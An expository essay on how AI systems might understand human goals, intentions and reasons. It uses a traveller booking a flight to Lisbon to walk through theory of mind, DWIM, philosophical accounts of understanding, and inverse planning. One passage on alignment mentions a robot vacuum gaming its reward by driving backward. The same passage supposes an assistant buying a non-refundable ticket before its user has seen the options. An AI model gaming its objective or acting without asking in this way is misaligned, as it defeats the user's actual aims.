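# What It Means for AI Systems to Understand Human Goals, Reasons and Preferences

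## From words and movements to a person's aims

For people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI), understanding a person means knowing what that person is trying to achieve, what they want and why, as well as what they said or did. Psychologists have studied how children and animals come to treat others as having beliefs and wishes, and philosophers have asked what an intention or a reason is. Computer scientists write programs that infer a user's goal from words, clicks or movements. Their work matters more in practice now that companies sell AI assistants that book and buy things for people.

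Suppose Ana asks the assistant on her phone, "Can you find me the cheapest Friday flight to Lisbon?" The assistant lists several. The cheapest leaves on Friday evening, stops overnight and lands around noon on Saturday. Ana scrolls past it and books a direct flight, which costs much more and lands on Friday night. Her father is in hospital in Lisbon, and she has promised to be with him on Saturday morning. She hasn't told the assistant either of these things.

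Speech recognition turns the sound of Ana's voice into ten words of text. Even a flawless transcript doesn't show her aim, because a tourist, a football fan or a worried daughter could equally have said the same words.

Linguists divide language understanding into semantics and pragmatics. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) describes semantics as the meaning of words and sentences, and pragmatics as dealing with context and with what people convey beyond the language itself. In its example, someone is pounding nails into an expensive coffee table and a bystander yells "What are you doing?!" The bystander is asking why, but also conveying that the hammering is unexpected and unwelcome. Ana's sentence is literally a yes-or-no question about what the assistant can do, but she is also making a request. A program that only answered "yes"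 would get the semantics right and miss the request. It also needs pragmatics to infer that she means the coming Friday and probably wants one seat, for herself.

Activity recognition software labels what somebody is doing, using video, sensors or a log of clicks. For Ana, the accurate label would be "comparing flights". In *Dark, Beyond Deep*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2020) complained that computer vision research had concentrated on "what" is "where" and neglected "why" and "how". One of their pictures shows a kitchen with an upside-down ketchup bottle. A program can locate the bottle, but a person also sees that someone left it upside down so that gravity would bring the ketchup to the opening, an intent that no pixel shows. Their verdict on the vision systems of 2020 is out of date, but the distinction between "what" and "why" does not depend on it.

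A single large model may now produce the transcript, the request and the activity label together, and may also guess that there is a family emergency. The important difference is in what information each output provides. Someone with only the transcript, the request and the activity label does not know that Ana intends to be in Lisbon by Saturday morning, wants to see her father, or paid more because of a promise.

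Suppose the hospital discharges her father on Thursday. A program that had learned from her choice only that she dislikes stopovers would still expect her to fly direct. Someone who knows about the hospital and the promise would expect her to reconsider. She might take the cheap flight, go another weekend, or fly direct anyway because her father will need help at home. An observer who knows her reason can't be sure which she will do, but does know that the discharge matters and what to ask her about.

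Suppose a train would reach Lisbon before the direct flight. Neither the label "comparing flights" nor a request for a flight covers a train, but flying was only a means for Ana, so the train is an option. Any arrival before Saturday morning would keep her promise, so the train's earlier arrival is an advantage only if she also wants to see her father as soon as she can.

### Goals, wants and reasons

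Everyday words for these things overlap, but researchers use them more narrowly. A *goal* is a state of affairs that a person acts to bring about. Ana's goal is to be at her father's bedside on Saturday morning. According to the entry on action in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people commonly adopt a goal after assessing their options overall, and they are aware of what they are doing and what they are doing it for. Ana, for example, could immediately explain why she was scrolling if anyone asked.

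An *intention* is a plan, often a partial one, that a person has committed to. Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which are then used in further practical reasoning. Ana, for example, intends to travel to Lisbon on Friday. She decided to go before she knew which flight she would take, and she has not yet thought about how to get from the airport to the hospital. Because she has decided, she spends the evening working out how to get there and no longer considers whether to go. Two people can share a goal but intend different things. Ana's brother might aim to be at the same bedside but intend to drive. An intention also does not include consequences that a person merely foresees. Ana expects to be short of money next month because of the more expensive ticket, but that is not part of her plan.

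A *desire* is a state of wanting something. Desires can conflict, and a person need not act on them. Ana wants to save money and to see her father, but her booking serves only one of these desires. She also wants him to recover, but she cannot intend his recovery because it is not something she can do.

A *preference* ranks one option over another, whereas a desire can have a single object. Ana prefers the direct flight to the overnight one, but we can't tell why from the ranking alone. A traveller with a bad back would rank the flights the same way, as would someone afraid of missing connections. The discharge on Thursday might reverse Ana's ranking but wouldn't change theirs.

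Reasons explain why a person pursues an aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), most contemporary philosophers begin by distinguishing two kinds. A *motivating reason* is a consideration in the light of which a person acts. Ana's is that she promised to be there on Saturday morning. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it moves the person. An earlier version of the entry appealed to the judgement of a well-informed, impartial observer. If the hospital admits visitors on Saturday only until noon, that rule is a normative reason for Ana to take the direct flight, even though she has never heard of it.

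A consideration can also move a person to act without counting in favour of the action. Suppose the hospital discharges Ana's father on Thursday and nobody tells her. On Saturday she still hurries to the ward because she thinks he is there, but that thought no longer counts in favour of going, because it is false. An assistant that served only the considerations that move her would order a taxi to the hospital, while one that also had access to the facts and could see how they affect her trip would tell her that he is at home.

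*Theory of mind* is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and other mental states to someone and to use them to explain or predict what that person does. Unlike the earlier terms, which describe Ana and her situation, it describes whoever is trying to make sense of her. A friend who hears about the hospital and expects Ana to skip the overnight flight is using it.

### Chimpanzees and false beliefs

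The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee attributes purposes and knowledge to others. They called such attributions a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the attributions can be used to predict behaviour.

Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had learned a simplified visual language and had watched a lot of commercial television. They showed her thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage, struggling to reach bananas. The bananas were overhead, outside the bars, outside with a box in the way, or outside with a box full of cement blocks in the way. The trainer paused each tape near its end, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room so that he could not give away the answer. Sarah chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on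 the problem with the cement blocks, and she got the last three trials of that problem right.

The meaning of the score is less clear, and Premack and Woodruff considered several explanations. Sarah was not simply matching objects, since every object appeared in every scene. She might have been completing a familiar sequence, since she had reached and climbed for things all her life. Or she might have picked what she herself would do in the cage. On this reading, which they called empathy, she attributes a purpose to the actor but infers nothing about what the actor knows. They favoured a fuller reading, in which Sarah took the actor to want the banana and to know how to get it. They conceded that the experiment could not settle the question and proposed others that might. For instance, if Sarah's choices changed with the identity of the actor, she could not merely be choosing what she would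 do herself. Twenty years later, in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Heyes (1998) judged that this line of research had made no substantial progress, in contrast to the research on children.

The same doubts apply to a booking program. Customers who scroll past an overnight stop may usually buy a direct flight, and a program trained on a million bookings could put the direct flight at the top of Ana's screen based only on that pattern. It would predict her choice correctly without attributing any aim or preference to her. A change such as her father's discharge would expose the difference between this program and one that understood her aim.

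Psychologists found a sharper test in cases where someone is mistaken. As long as Ana is right about where her father is, an observer can predict where she will go from his location alone, without considering her beliefs. If he has gone home and she does not know it, that prediction will be wrong. Bloom and German (2000) explain that a child who passes such a test would show that they understand people's actions depend on their mental states, not directly on the state of the world.

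Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner designed a false-belief task for children in 1983. *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted it into what became the standard version. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for the marble. A child who points to the basket passes. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was in the beginning, to check that a child who fails has followed and remembered the story.

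Every child answered the control questions correctly. On the question about Sally, 23 of the 27 typically developing children, whose average age was about four and a half, passed both trials, as did 12 of the 14 children with Down's syndrome. Sixteen of the 20 autistic children failed, all by pointing to where the marble really was. Baron-Cohen and colleagues concluded that autistic children as a group fail to employ a theory of mind. Later researchers repeatedly failed to replicate that result, and the conclusion is now disputed, but the task is still widely used.

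The finding about age has held up better. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) cite replications and meta-analyses in which children younger than four or five typically fail by answering with the object's real location. But Bloom and German point out that the child has to follow two characters through a story, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, and keep both locations in mind, so a child might understand false belief and still fail the task. Perner and Roessler (2012), in *From infants’ to children's appreciation of belief*, discuss growing evidence that infants are already sensitive to false beliefs in tasks that register what they expect without asking them for a judgement. They attribute this sensitivity to implicit knowledge of regularities in how people behave. So even with human children, a pass or a fail needs interpretation before it counts as evidence about understanding.

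### "Do What I Mean"

Programmers had meanwhile given the name "Do What I Mean", or DWIM, to the wish for a machine that grasps its user's meaning. In *History of Interlisp*, Teitelman recalls that when he started to program in FORTRAN in 1960, he was appalled by an error message pointing out that he had misspelled a particular word. He wondered why the compiler did not carry on if it could identify the word he meant. Some years later he was working at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters, and it struck him that any competent programmer looking over his shoulder would have understood what he was typing, even without knowing what he was trying to accomplish. He built this idea into a version of the programming language Lisp as DWIM, which dates from 1970 according to him and from 1968 according to Xerox's *1983 Interlisp Reference Manual*.

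Ordinarily, Lisp stopped with an error when a program called a function that did not exist. With DWIM switched on, it first compared the unknown word with a list of words likely in that context and measured how closely each matched, allowing for common slips such as doubled or transposed letters. If the match was very close, DWIM made the correction and displayed a notice. Otherwise, the user had to approve the correction first. The *DWIM* chapter of the Interlisp-D Reference Manual works through a short factorial program full of misspelled names and of 9s and 0s typed in place of parentheses because the user had failed to press the shift key. DWIM repairs five errors during the calculation, and the program returns 6, the factorial of 3.

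DWIM did less than its name suggests. It recovered the words that a user had meant to type. According to the manual, another programmer could correct errors of this type "without any information about the purpose of the program". If Ana had typed "Lisbom", the same technique would have fixed it. But DWIM ran only after an error, and her actual request contains none, so the system would have returned the overnight flight as a correct result.

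The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell learned to program on a Lisp machine with a DWIM command, which she recalls worked surprisingly often. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), she calls it a microcosm of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Her examples show why alignment researchers worry about systems that follow a request but miss its aim. In one, a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture rewarded speed and penalized collisions of the front bumper, and the robot started driving backward. That was harmless, but if Ana's assistant has her bank card, it may buy the cheapest Friday flight, non-refundable, before she has seen the list. It will have done exactly as she asked, but she will break her promise. According to the DWIM manual, a wrong correction did no harm because users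 could undo it, except when a destructive operation ran before anyone could interrupt. The more an assistant can do without asking, the more of its actions fall under that exception. Mitchell quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who says that combining a highly competent machine with people who cannot specify their preferences completely and correctly is enough to assure catastrophe. She doubts the assumption behind this, that a machine could surpass people at every cognitive task and still lack common sense. If she is right, a very capable assistant would know why Ana scrolled past the cheap flight, though Ana would still need it to act on that knowledge.

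## What it takes to understand a person

Two people could agree about everything an assistant did in dealing with Ana and still disagree about whether it understood her, because they mean different things by "understand". Philosophers often begin with the everyday idea that to understand something is to see how its parts fit together. Grimm's *Understanding as an Intellectual Virtue* (2017) notes that someone might know a lot about cricket without really understanding it.

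Beyond that starting point, accounts of understanding differ. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options as they apply to AI, without defending any of them. The researchers aim to help people arguing about a system tell whether they disagree about the facts or about what understanding is.

They give every claim the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is the target. S might be a class of models, one trained model, a trained model with tools such as web access, or people and machines taken together. A bare language model has no information about Ana, but the same model with access to her messages could find out about the hospital. T also has to be specific. An assistant might understand Ana's taste in flights without understanding what she is trying to do this weekend, so "the assistant understands Ana" is too vague to assess.

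### A look-up table and an equation

Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP holds a table of observed falls and returns the matching entry. EQUATION uses Newton's laws to compute the distance as *d* = ½*gt*², where *t* is the time and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds, that gives 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air resistance, which slowed the real objects, so EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP for times the table covers. On the same test, LOOK-UP is right for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%.

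A scientist called Dr Benchmark thinks test performance is at least part of what understanding is, and so ranks LOOK-UP higher. Dr Decode treats the score only as indirect evidence of understanding, and ranks EQUATION higher because it contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only a list. They agree on every score but disagree about what constitutes understanding and what is merely evidence of it, so another test wouldn't settle the matter.

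Dr Decode holds a *model-based account*, on which understanding consists in a system's internal properties, such as its representations of the target. Defenders of such an account must say which internal properties count and find a reliable way to detect them. An internal model that has no effect on behaviour also doesn't seem to be enough. If a person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but the person kept misapplying it, most of us would hesitate to say that they understood the law.

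On an *ability-based account*, understanding consists in what a system can do with respect to the target. Chen and colleagues cite Wittgenstein as a precedent, and others have drawn from him the view that someone understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately, whatever is in their head. People who hold an ability-based account can disagree with Dr Benchmark. If the table has no entry for two and a half seconds, LOOK-UP fails, while EQUATION returns 30.6 metres. So if the ability that matters is predicting falls in general, EQUATION has more of it despite its lower score. But any test covers finitely many cases, so somebody has to decide how far beyond them the ability extends. Scores can also mislead, since a system may do well because its developers tuned it to the test, or badly because the test conditions hid something it could do.

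### Ana's bookings and Ana's aims

The same contrast applies to a person. Suppose a program called TABLE stores every trip Ana has booked, along with the options she saw, and predicts that she will do whatever she did in the most similar case. Another program, AIMS, stores where she is trying to be, by when, for whose sake, and roughly what she would give up to get there. It predicts that she will choose something that serves those aims. TABLE could easily predict her ordinary bookings better, because it captures her habit of choosing aisle seats and her loyalty to one airline. AIMS leaves these out, much as EQUATION leaves out air resistance.

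If the hospital had moved Ana's father to Porto on Thursday and told her, TABLE would still predict a direct flight to Lisbon, because its most similar case is a Friday search for Lisbon. AIMS would replace Lisbon with Porto and predict a flight or train that gets her there before Saturday morning.

Adding a row for Porto would fix one gap in TABLE, but it would also need rows for cases where Ana's brother went in her place, her father asked her to stay at home, or the airline went on strike. A table covering every combination of ten such circumstances, each of which either holds or doesn't, needs 1,024 rows, and one covering thirty needs more than a billion. The philosopher Ned Block suggested that a system relying on look-up tables might mimic intelligence but lack understanding. A complete TABLE would be such a system. On an ability-based account, it understands Ana because it answers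 every question correctly, but on a model-based account it doesn't, because nothing in it represents a father, a promise or a deadline.

No company could fill in that table, so in practice a system that correctly answers many new questions about Ana probably contains something like AIMS. Someone who holds a model-based account can therefore treat good answers as strong evidence of understanding, while denying that understanding consists in giving them.

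Ana is more complex than a falling object, partly because she may not know herself what she would do if her father asked her to stay at home. The correct answer is then a range of likely responses, and a program that confidently predicted one of them would be making a mistake.

### Where the model came from, and what it feels

Chen and colleagues describe two further requirements that people might add to either account. One concerns causal history, or *etiology*. Suppose an image classifier assigns a picture to "class 949". One can find out what class 949 is from the classifier's history. The training pictures in that class showed strawberries, and the people who labelled them were referring to strawberries.

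Their example about a person involves an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many sessions. The system has never met another woman, Alex B., but she is so similar to Alex that sessions with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. If it seems right to say that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., the difference can only lie in the system's history, since its internal state fits both women equally well.

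A less mysterious explanation for that intuition may be that the model is connected to Alex and will be updated as she changes. If Alex loses her job and mentions it at the next session, the system's model of her changes, but nothing in the system changes if Alex B. loses hers. Suppose that both women stop talking to the system and neither changes. The model is then equally accurate about both, and anyone who still says that it understands only Alex must think that history matters for its own sake.

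The other possible requirement is *phenomenology*, or subjective experience. Chen and colleagues quote the philosopher Stephen Turner on a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't had the experiences that go with understanding the word.

To show how these views conflict, Chen and colleagues imagine four scientists debating whether an AI system understands anxiety. Dr M has decoded intermediate layers that correspond to key features of anxiety. Dr A has excellent benchmark results. Dr E points to the system's training and its interactions in the world, and Dr P to an account of whether it experiences anxiety. The four could accept all of each other's data and still reach different conclusions. This would matter to a regulator deciding whether such a system may work as a therapist or prescribe medication. Chen and colleagues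 warn that the scientists will talk past one another until they say which account of understanding they hold.

Evidence that shows understanding in people may also fail to show it in machines. A high score on a bar exam is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because people who score well tend to have relevant knowledge, experience and the ability to handle new cases. An examiner cannot assume that a machine with the same score has them too.

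### *Verstehen*

The account so far applies to engines and tides as well as to Ana. Some philosophers think people are a special case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes a tradition, often called *Verstehen* (German for "understanding"), whose members hold that one kind of understanding of people requires reconstructing their perspectives from within. Its best-known advocate, Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911), argued that the human sciences, such as history, are about lived experience, which includes emotions and acts of will as well as beliefs. On his view, we understand an episode in someone's life when we see how it helps to realize their basic values. An observer would understand Ana's expensive ticket by seeing what her father and keeping her word mean to her.

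The sociologist Max Weber wanted *Verstehen* to serve causal explanation. In *Economy and Society* he distinguishes seeing that a man is chopping wood from understanding why, which might be to earn a wage, heat his house or work off his anger. He also recognized that an interpretation can make perfect sense of someone's behaviour and still be wrong. If an assistant wrongly guessed that Ana was flying to a wedding, the guess would make sense of her choice of flight but not explain it.

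Positivist critics of the tradition objected that people easily project their own concerns onto others, and that reliving an experience does not explain it, since a person can live through something without understanding why it happened. Critical Theorists argued that a person's own perspective often hides what drives their behaviour, such as motives they don't acknowledge or the economic conditions they live under. If guilt about a long absence moves Ana more than her promise does, an observer who faithfully adopts her perspective will miss it. Hans-Georg Gadamer thought that nobody can step outside their own concerns, and that understanding others means letting their outlook and one's own merge to some extent.

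### Seeing an aim as worth pursuing

Grimm defends a moderate version of the *Verstehen* idea. He begins with the natural world, where he thinks understanding means grasping how things depend on one another. For example, a child sees a helium balloon rise and works out that the helium made the difference. She can then answer what the philosopher James Woodward calls "What if things had been different?" questions. A balloon of another colour would still have risen, but one without helium would not.

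Minds are also systems in which things depend on one another, so the same approach should help an observer partly understand people. Grimm imagines a traveller from a remote part of the universe who studies a human being and learns how the person's beliefs, desires and fears produce their actions. He thinks the person might still complain that the traveller didn't "really" understand them, because the traveller doesn't know what it is like to be human.

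He separates two senses of "what it's like". The *phenomenal* sense is how something feels, such as the taste of vanilla ice cream. The *attitudinal* sense is what it would be like to care about things as another person does, with the same worries and hopes, and he considers this sense more fundamental to understanding others. It requires an observer to temporarily set aside their own beliefs and desires and take on the other person's, along with cultural assumptions that person has probably never noticed. An observer who does this for Ana can imagine a Saturday morning at the bedside mattering more than the price of the ticket.

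Taking up an aim in this way doesn't mean approving of it. Grimm cites the classicist Mary Beard, who tried to imagine what Romans at the slave market in Ephesus were thinking and guessed that they saw themselves as doing their shopping. A historian can see what seemed good to the buyers and still condemn what they did. An essay from USC Dornsife goes further and argues that understanding people at their worst can mean grasping their agency rather than what is good about them.

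According to *On understanding people, structure, desires, and ourselves* (Morales-Carbonell, 2021), Grimm holds that an observer can't see an aim as worth pursuing just by knowing enough about how a person's beliefs and desires fit together. Grimm's reason is that judging something desirable seems to take a different mental attitude from tracing dependencies. Morales-Carbonell disagrees. If "desirable" meant only that somebody could desire the thing, nearly everything would qualify, so he takes Grimm to mean that the observer could desire it. Observers would then be judging their own abilities, which they can do in the same ways that they judge whether someone else could want chocolate, by looking at past behaviour, looking at similar people, or imagining the situation. He concludes that in many cases no special attitude is necessary. He also allows for another way of understanding people,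 in which observers bring themselves to desire what the other person desires.

His argument helps a human observer more than a machine. An assistant that cannot want anything would correctly judge that it could not want to sit at the bedside. Its developers might reply that it only needs to imagine a version of itself that is a daughter who has made a promise. But Morales-Carbonell warns that if the imagined self is allowed to differ too much from the real one, almost anything becomes desirable again. So whether a machine could meet Grimm's condition depends on whether it must care about things itself or only represent accurately what Ana cares about.

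Even so, Grimm (2016) argues in *Why Study History?* that historical and scientific understanding are very similar. O'Brien stresses a difference in *Rationalizing Inquiry and Historical Understanding*, a reply to a related paper of his. She argues that readers of literary non-fiction gain a specific kind of understanding of the people in it only if they evaluate those people's reasons and actions. For an assistant, this would mean judging whether a promise to a sick parent is a good reason to pay more for a ticket, as well as predicting that Ana will treat it as one.

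### Theory, simulation and interaction

Philosophers and psychologists have three main accounts of how people understand each other, and a machine would need different things under each.

According to *theory-theory*, people use a body of generalizations about the mind, most of which they could not state. One might be that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want, unless they want something else more. A friend who knows about Ana's promise and the flight times can use this to infer that she will avoid the overnight stop. A machine would need to represent such generalizations and fill in what Ana wants and believes. It would not have to resemble her in any way, and could in principle learn the generalizations from text.

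According to *simulation theory*, people use their own minds as a model of someone else's. The friend imagines having a father in hospital and a promise to keep, uses her own decision-making to work out what she would do, and attributes the result to Ana. *The Mental Simulation Debate* (1994) traces the idea back to the philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood, who wrote that historians re-enact the thoughts of the people they study. *Empathy’s Role in Understanding Persons, Literature, and Art* (Petraschka and Werner, 2023) points out that Barack Obama's description of empathy as the ability to put ourselves in someone else's shoes resembles simulation theory.

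To simulate Ana, a machine would need a way of making decisions that it could run on her beliefs and wants instead of its own information. If it had information that the hospital had discharged her father, and Ana didn't know this, it would have to keep that fact out of the simulation, much as a child has to set aside the marble's real location to say where Sally will look. The machine would also have to resemble Ana in relevant ways. A system that never gets tired might run the simulation perfectly and still underestimate how much she dreads a night in an airport. Philosophers dispute how far simulation differs from using a theory. If the imagined inputs and outputs are descriptions of what someone believes and intends, a process that reliably leads from one to the other begins to look like an unwritten theory.

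The philosopher Shaun Gallagher's *interaction theory* holds that we usually see what people are up to in their movements and expressions, and understand them by responding to them. It rejects the assumption that other people's minds are hidden and that we mostly work them out by observing them. On this account, an assistant that silently inferred Ana's aim from her scrolling would be a poor example of understanding. A better one would notice that she had paused over the cheap flight, ask whether she needed to arrive by a certain time, and adjust to her answer. Some of the understanding might then belong to Ana and the assistant together, which fits Chen and colleagues' framework, where a person and a machine can be treated as one system. If understanding exists only in such exchanges, a program that read the transcript afterwards could explain Ana's behaviour but would not understand her.

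More than one of these accounts can be right. A person might simulate a close friend, rely on generalizations for a stranger from another culture, and ask when both methods fail.

### Does understanding grief require having felt it?

Chen and colleagues discuss the idea that to truly understand someone who is grieving, we have to put ourselves in their shoes, and that this takes an experience of what grief is like. Suppose Ana's father dies. Spelled out, the argument against her assistant runs as follows:

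1. To understand Ana in her grief, one has to grasp what grief is like.
2. Nobody can grasp what grief is like without having felt grief or something like it.
3. The assistant has never felt anything like grief.
4. Therefore, the assistant does not understand Ana in her grief.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

It is close to a truism that understanding Ana's experience itself requires grasping what grief is like, but it is much less obvious that understanding what she will want over the next month does. An observer might know that she will put off emptying her father's flat, that a call from his bank will upset her, and that she would rather have a friend sit with her than offer advice. It is an open question how much of this depends on knowing how grief feels. Understanding in Grimm's attitudinal sense, in which the observer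 imagines caring as Ana does, might be enough for most of it.

Even if nobody can grasp grief without having felt it, the experience may be a cause of understanding rather than part of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that experiencing love may be the only way to build an internal model of it, but that the understanding consists of the resulting representation, not the experience. For example, a nurse who lost her father twenty years ago might feel no grief now but still understand Ana through what the experience left behind. Someone who thinks experience is part of understanding can answer that the nurse briefly feels some of the old grief again whenever she thinks about Ana.

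The reply doesn't show that a machine could understand grief. If having felt grief is the only way to acquire the right representation, a system that has never felt it won't have one. A defender of the machine also needs to argue that there is another way, most obviously through language. A model's training text includes many accounts by bereaved people, so other people's grief is part of the model's causal history. Whether their experience can produce the same representation in the model is partly an empirical question. People who think experience is required say that someone who has never been in love will apply the concept of love unreliably. If so, a system that has never grieved should make mistakes about unfamiliar cases of grief, and if it doesn't, their argument loses force. That result wouldn't count against the view that experience is itself part of understanding.

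The phrase "something like it" in the second premise is also vague. Dinishak (2023), in *Empathy, Like-mindedness, and Autism*, uses research on autism to examine how alike people need to be to understand each other. She draws attention to affective, sensory, perceptual and cognitive likeness, which she says others have largely neglected. The nurse may have lost a father, as Ana has, but react differently from her to noise, company or a change of routine, so having grieved does not guarantee that she will understand Ana correctly.

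Chen and colleagues point out that researchers have no widely accepted way to measure subjective experience, so nobody can directly check whether the assistant has ever felt anything like grief. Users' impressions don't settle the question either. Some people attribute feelings to AI systems, and empathetic messages lose their perceived value once readers learn that a machine wrote them, but both findings only describe how people perceive AI.

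### A working standard

These disputes won't be settled soon, but we can define a usable standard without settling them. A system understands a person, in some part of their life, to the extent that it correctly answers "what if things had been different?" questions about them using representations that track the person's own states.

A representation tracks Ana's states only if it would have been different had she wanted something else, and if it changes when the system gets evidence that she has changed her mind. It must also help produce the system's answers, which rules out a model of Ana that the system never uses. A correct answer can be a range of possibilities, or an acknowledgment that Ana hasn't decided. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, since a system may handle a move to Porto correctly but fail when her father asks her to stay at home.

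AIMS meets the standard on the Porto question if it built its picture of Ana's aims from her messages, her behaviour or what she told it. A complete TABLE would not, however many answers it got right. An assistant that assumed every expensive ticket meant a family emergency would also fail, because although it would be right about Ana, it would have assumed the same if she had been a football fan.

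The standard combines the two core accounts with a modest requirement about causal history. Freeborn (2026) proposes a similar standard in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, where a system understands a property of a target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target, and supports reliable prediction. He argues that current deep learning systems often meet his standard but generally fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, partly because their internal models do little to unify what they cover.

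Some people will find the standard too strong. Those who hold a purely ability-based account will say that the complete TABLE understands Ana, because its answers are all right and they see no reason to require representations as well. Supporters of a purely model-based account will object to requiring correct answers, because a system might contain an excellent model of Ana that a quirk of its training prevents it from using. The standard also assumes that Ana has definite states to track. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, who tie beliefs and desires to their usefulness in prediction, would want to qualify that assumption.

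Others will find the standard too weak. Anyone who thinks experience is part of understanding will say that a system could meet it for a grieving person and still not understand her. An interaction theorist may object that a system could meet it without ever dealing with Ana, for instance by reading her messages. Grimm's traveller from a remote corner of the universe would also meet the standard easily, so anyone who sympathizes with the human being's complaint will want the system to see Ana's aims as worth pursuing too.

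## Goals and intentions inferred from action

Suppose Ana wonders on Monday whether to fly to Lisbon to see her father, and on Tuesday she decides to go. She wants to see him no more than she did on Monday, but she now regards the question as settled. Bratman thought this difference made intention a distinct mental state, one that can't be reduced to a strong desire plus a belief that one will act on it.

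On his account, intentions shape a person's later thinking, and Bridewell (2022) explains how in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*. An intention stores the result of deliberation, so on Friday Ana can act on Tuesday's decision without deliberating again. It also filters out plans that clash with it. When a friend invites her to lunch on Saturday, she doesn't weigh the lunch against the visit, because she has already ruled out being at home that day. Desires don't filter each other like this, so Ana can want both the lunch and the visit, but it would be irrational to intend both when she knows they clash. Because people usually carry out their intentions, her father can tell the nurses when to expect her.

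The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque put much of this into formal logic in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990). In their sense, Ana has made a choice if, out of all the futures she thinks possible, she has picked the ones in which she gets to Lisbon. She is committed if she sticks to that choice. She has a *persistent goal* if she believes something is not yet true, has chosen futures in which it becomes true, and will not give up the goal until she believes it has happened or never can. She intends an action if she has a persistent goal of having done it and of having known that she was about to do it.

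A person who could give up a goal only on these two grounds would be a fanatic. Ana would fly to Lisbon even after hearing that her father was at home, since the flight would still be possible. Cohen and Levesque therefore let a persistent goal depend on a further condition, which can be the person's reason for having it. If Ana's intention to fly depends on her father being in hospital there, she can drop it when she hears that he has left.

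### Four hard cases

Bratman's criteria explain why being short of money next month is not part of Ana's plan. She isn't looking for ways to run short, and she would welcome a plan that prevented it. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, she chooses this side effect in the weak sense that every future she has picked contains it. But it is not a persistent goal, because she would not look for another way to run short if the airline unexpectedly refunded half the fare.

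The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that actions are intentional *under a description*, so the same movement can be intentional in one respect and not in another. Bridewell cites her and gives the example of someone who reaches for a book and knocks over a cup of coffee. Reaching for the book and knocking over the cup were the same movement, but the person meant only to reach for the book. A camera that tracked the arm perfectly would not show which of these the person meant to do.

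Failed attempts show that an intention can exist without its result. If the bank declines Ana's card, her booking fails, but she still intended to make it and will probably try another card. A result can also match an intention by luck. Bridewell imagines a beginner at darts who aims for the bullseye three times, hits it once and misses widely twice. He reports experiments by Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe in which people expected an act to involve skill and awareness of carrying out the intention before they called it intentional. So an observer who looks only at results will miss some intentions and wrongly conclude that people did other things on purpose.

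Habits are less clear. Ana always picks an aisle seat, usually without thinking. She may be following a policy she settled on years ago, or she may just click where she always clicks. The difference shows when something gets in the way. If only window seats are left, she is committed to an aisle seat if she searches other flights for one, but not if she takes a window seat and barely notices. A habit can also work against an intention. On Friday, Ana might turn towards her office when she means to drive to the airport, and for several streets her route would suggest a goal she doesn't have.

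A deliberate omission involves no movement to interpret. Suppose Ana has not told her manager why she needs Friday afternoon off. She may have forgotten, or she may want to keep her family's troubles private. If she is keeping quiet on purpose, her intention will filter her other plans. She will avoid taking the hospital's calls at her desk and ask a colleague not to mention the reason. Cohen and Levesque's definition needs some adjustment to fit this case, because it covers things that the person believes are not yet true, and Ana's manager already doesn't know the reason. One way to make it fit is to describe Ana's goal as reaching the end of the month without her manager finding out.

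All four cases depend on what Ana would do if something went differently. An observer usually sees only what she did.

### From a choice back to a goal

*Inverse planning* is a method for inferring a person's goals and beliefs by asking which of them would make the observed actions a sensible plan. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it to vision. Computer graphics turns a description of a scene into an image, while someone looking at the image works back to the scene. Similarly, planning leads from goals and beliefs to actions, and an observer works back from the actions to the goals and beliefs.

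The observer starts with a list of hypotheses about what the person wants and believes, and gives each a *prior*, its probability before seeing what the person does. The observer also needs a *planner*, a model of how a person turns goals and beliefs into actions. For each hypothesis, the planner gives the probability of the action the person took. The observer then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying this probability by the prior and dividing by the total of these products over all the hypotheses, so that the results add up to 1. Each result is the hypothesis's *posterior*, or updated probability.

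The planner has to allow for mistakes. If it assumed that people always take the best option, one slip would rule out the true goal for good. The usual solution is *Boltzmann rationality*, a model in which better options are exponentially more likely but any option is possible:

P(a | g) = exp(β × U(a, g)) ÷ Σ exp(β × U(a′, g))

Here P(a | g) is the probability that a person with goal g takes action a, and U(a, g) is how good that action is for the goal. The sum runs over every available action a′. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action.

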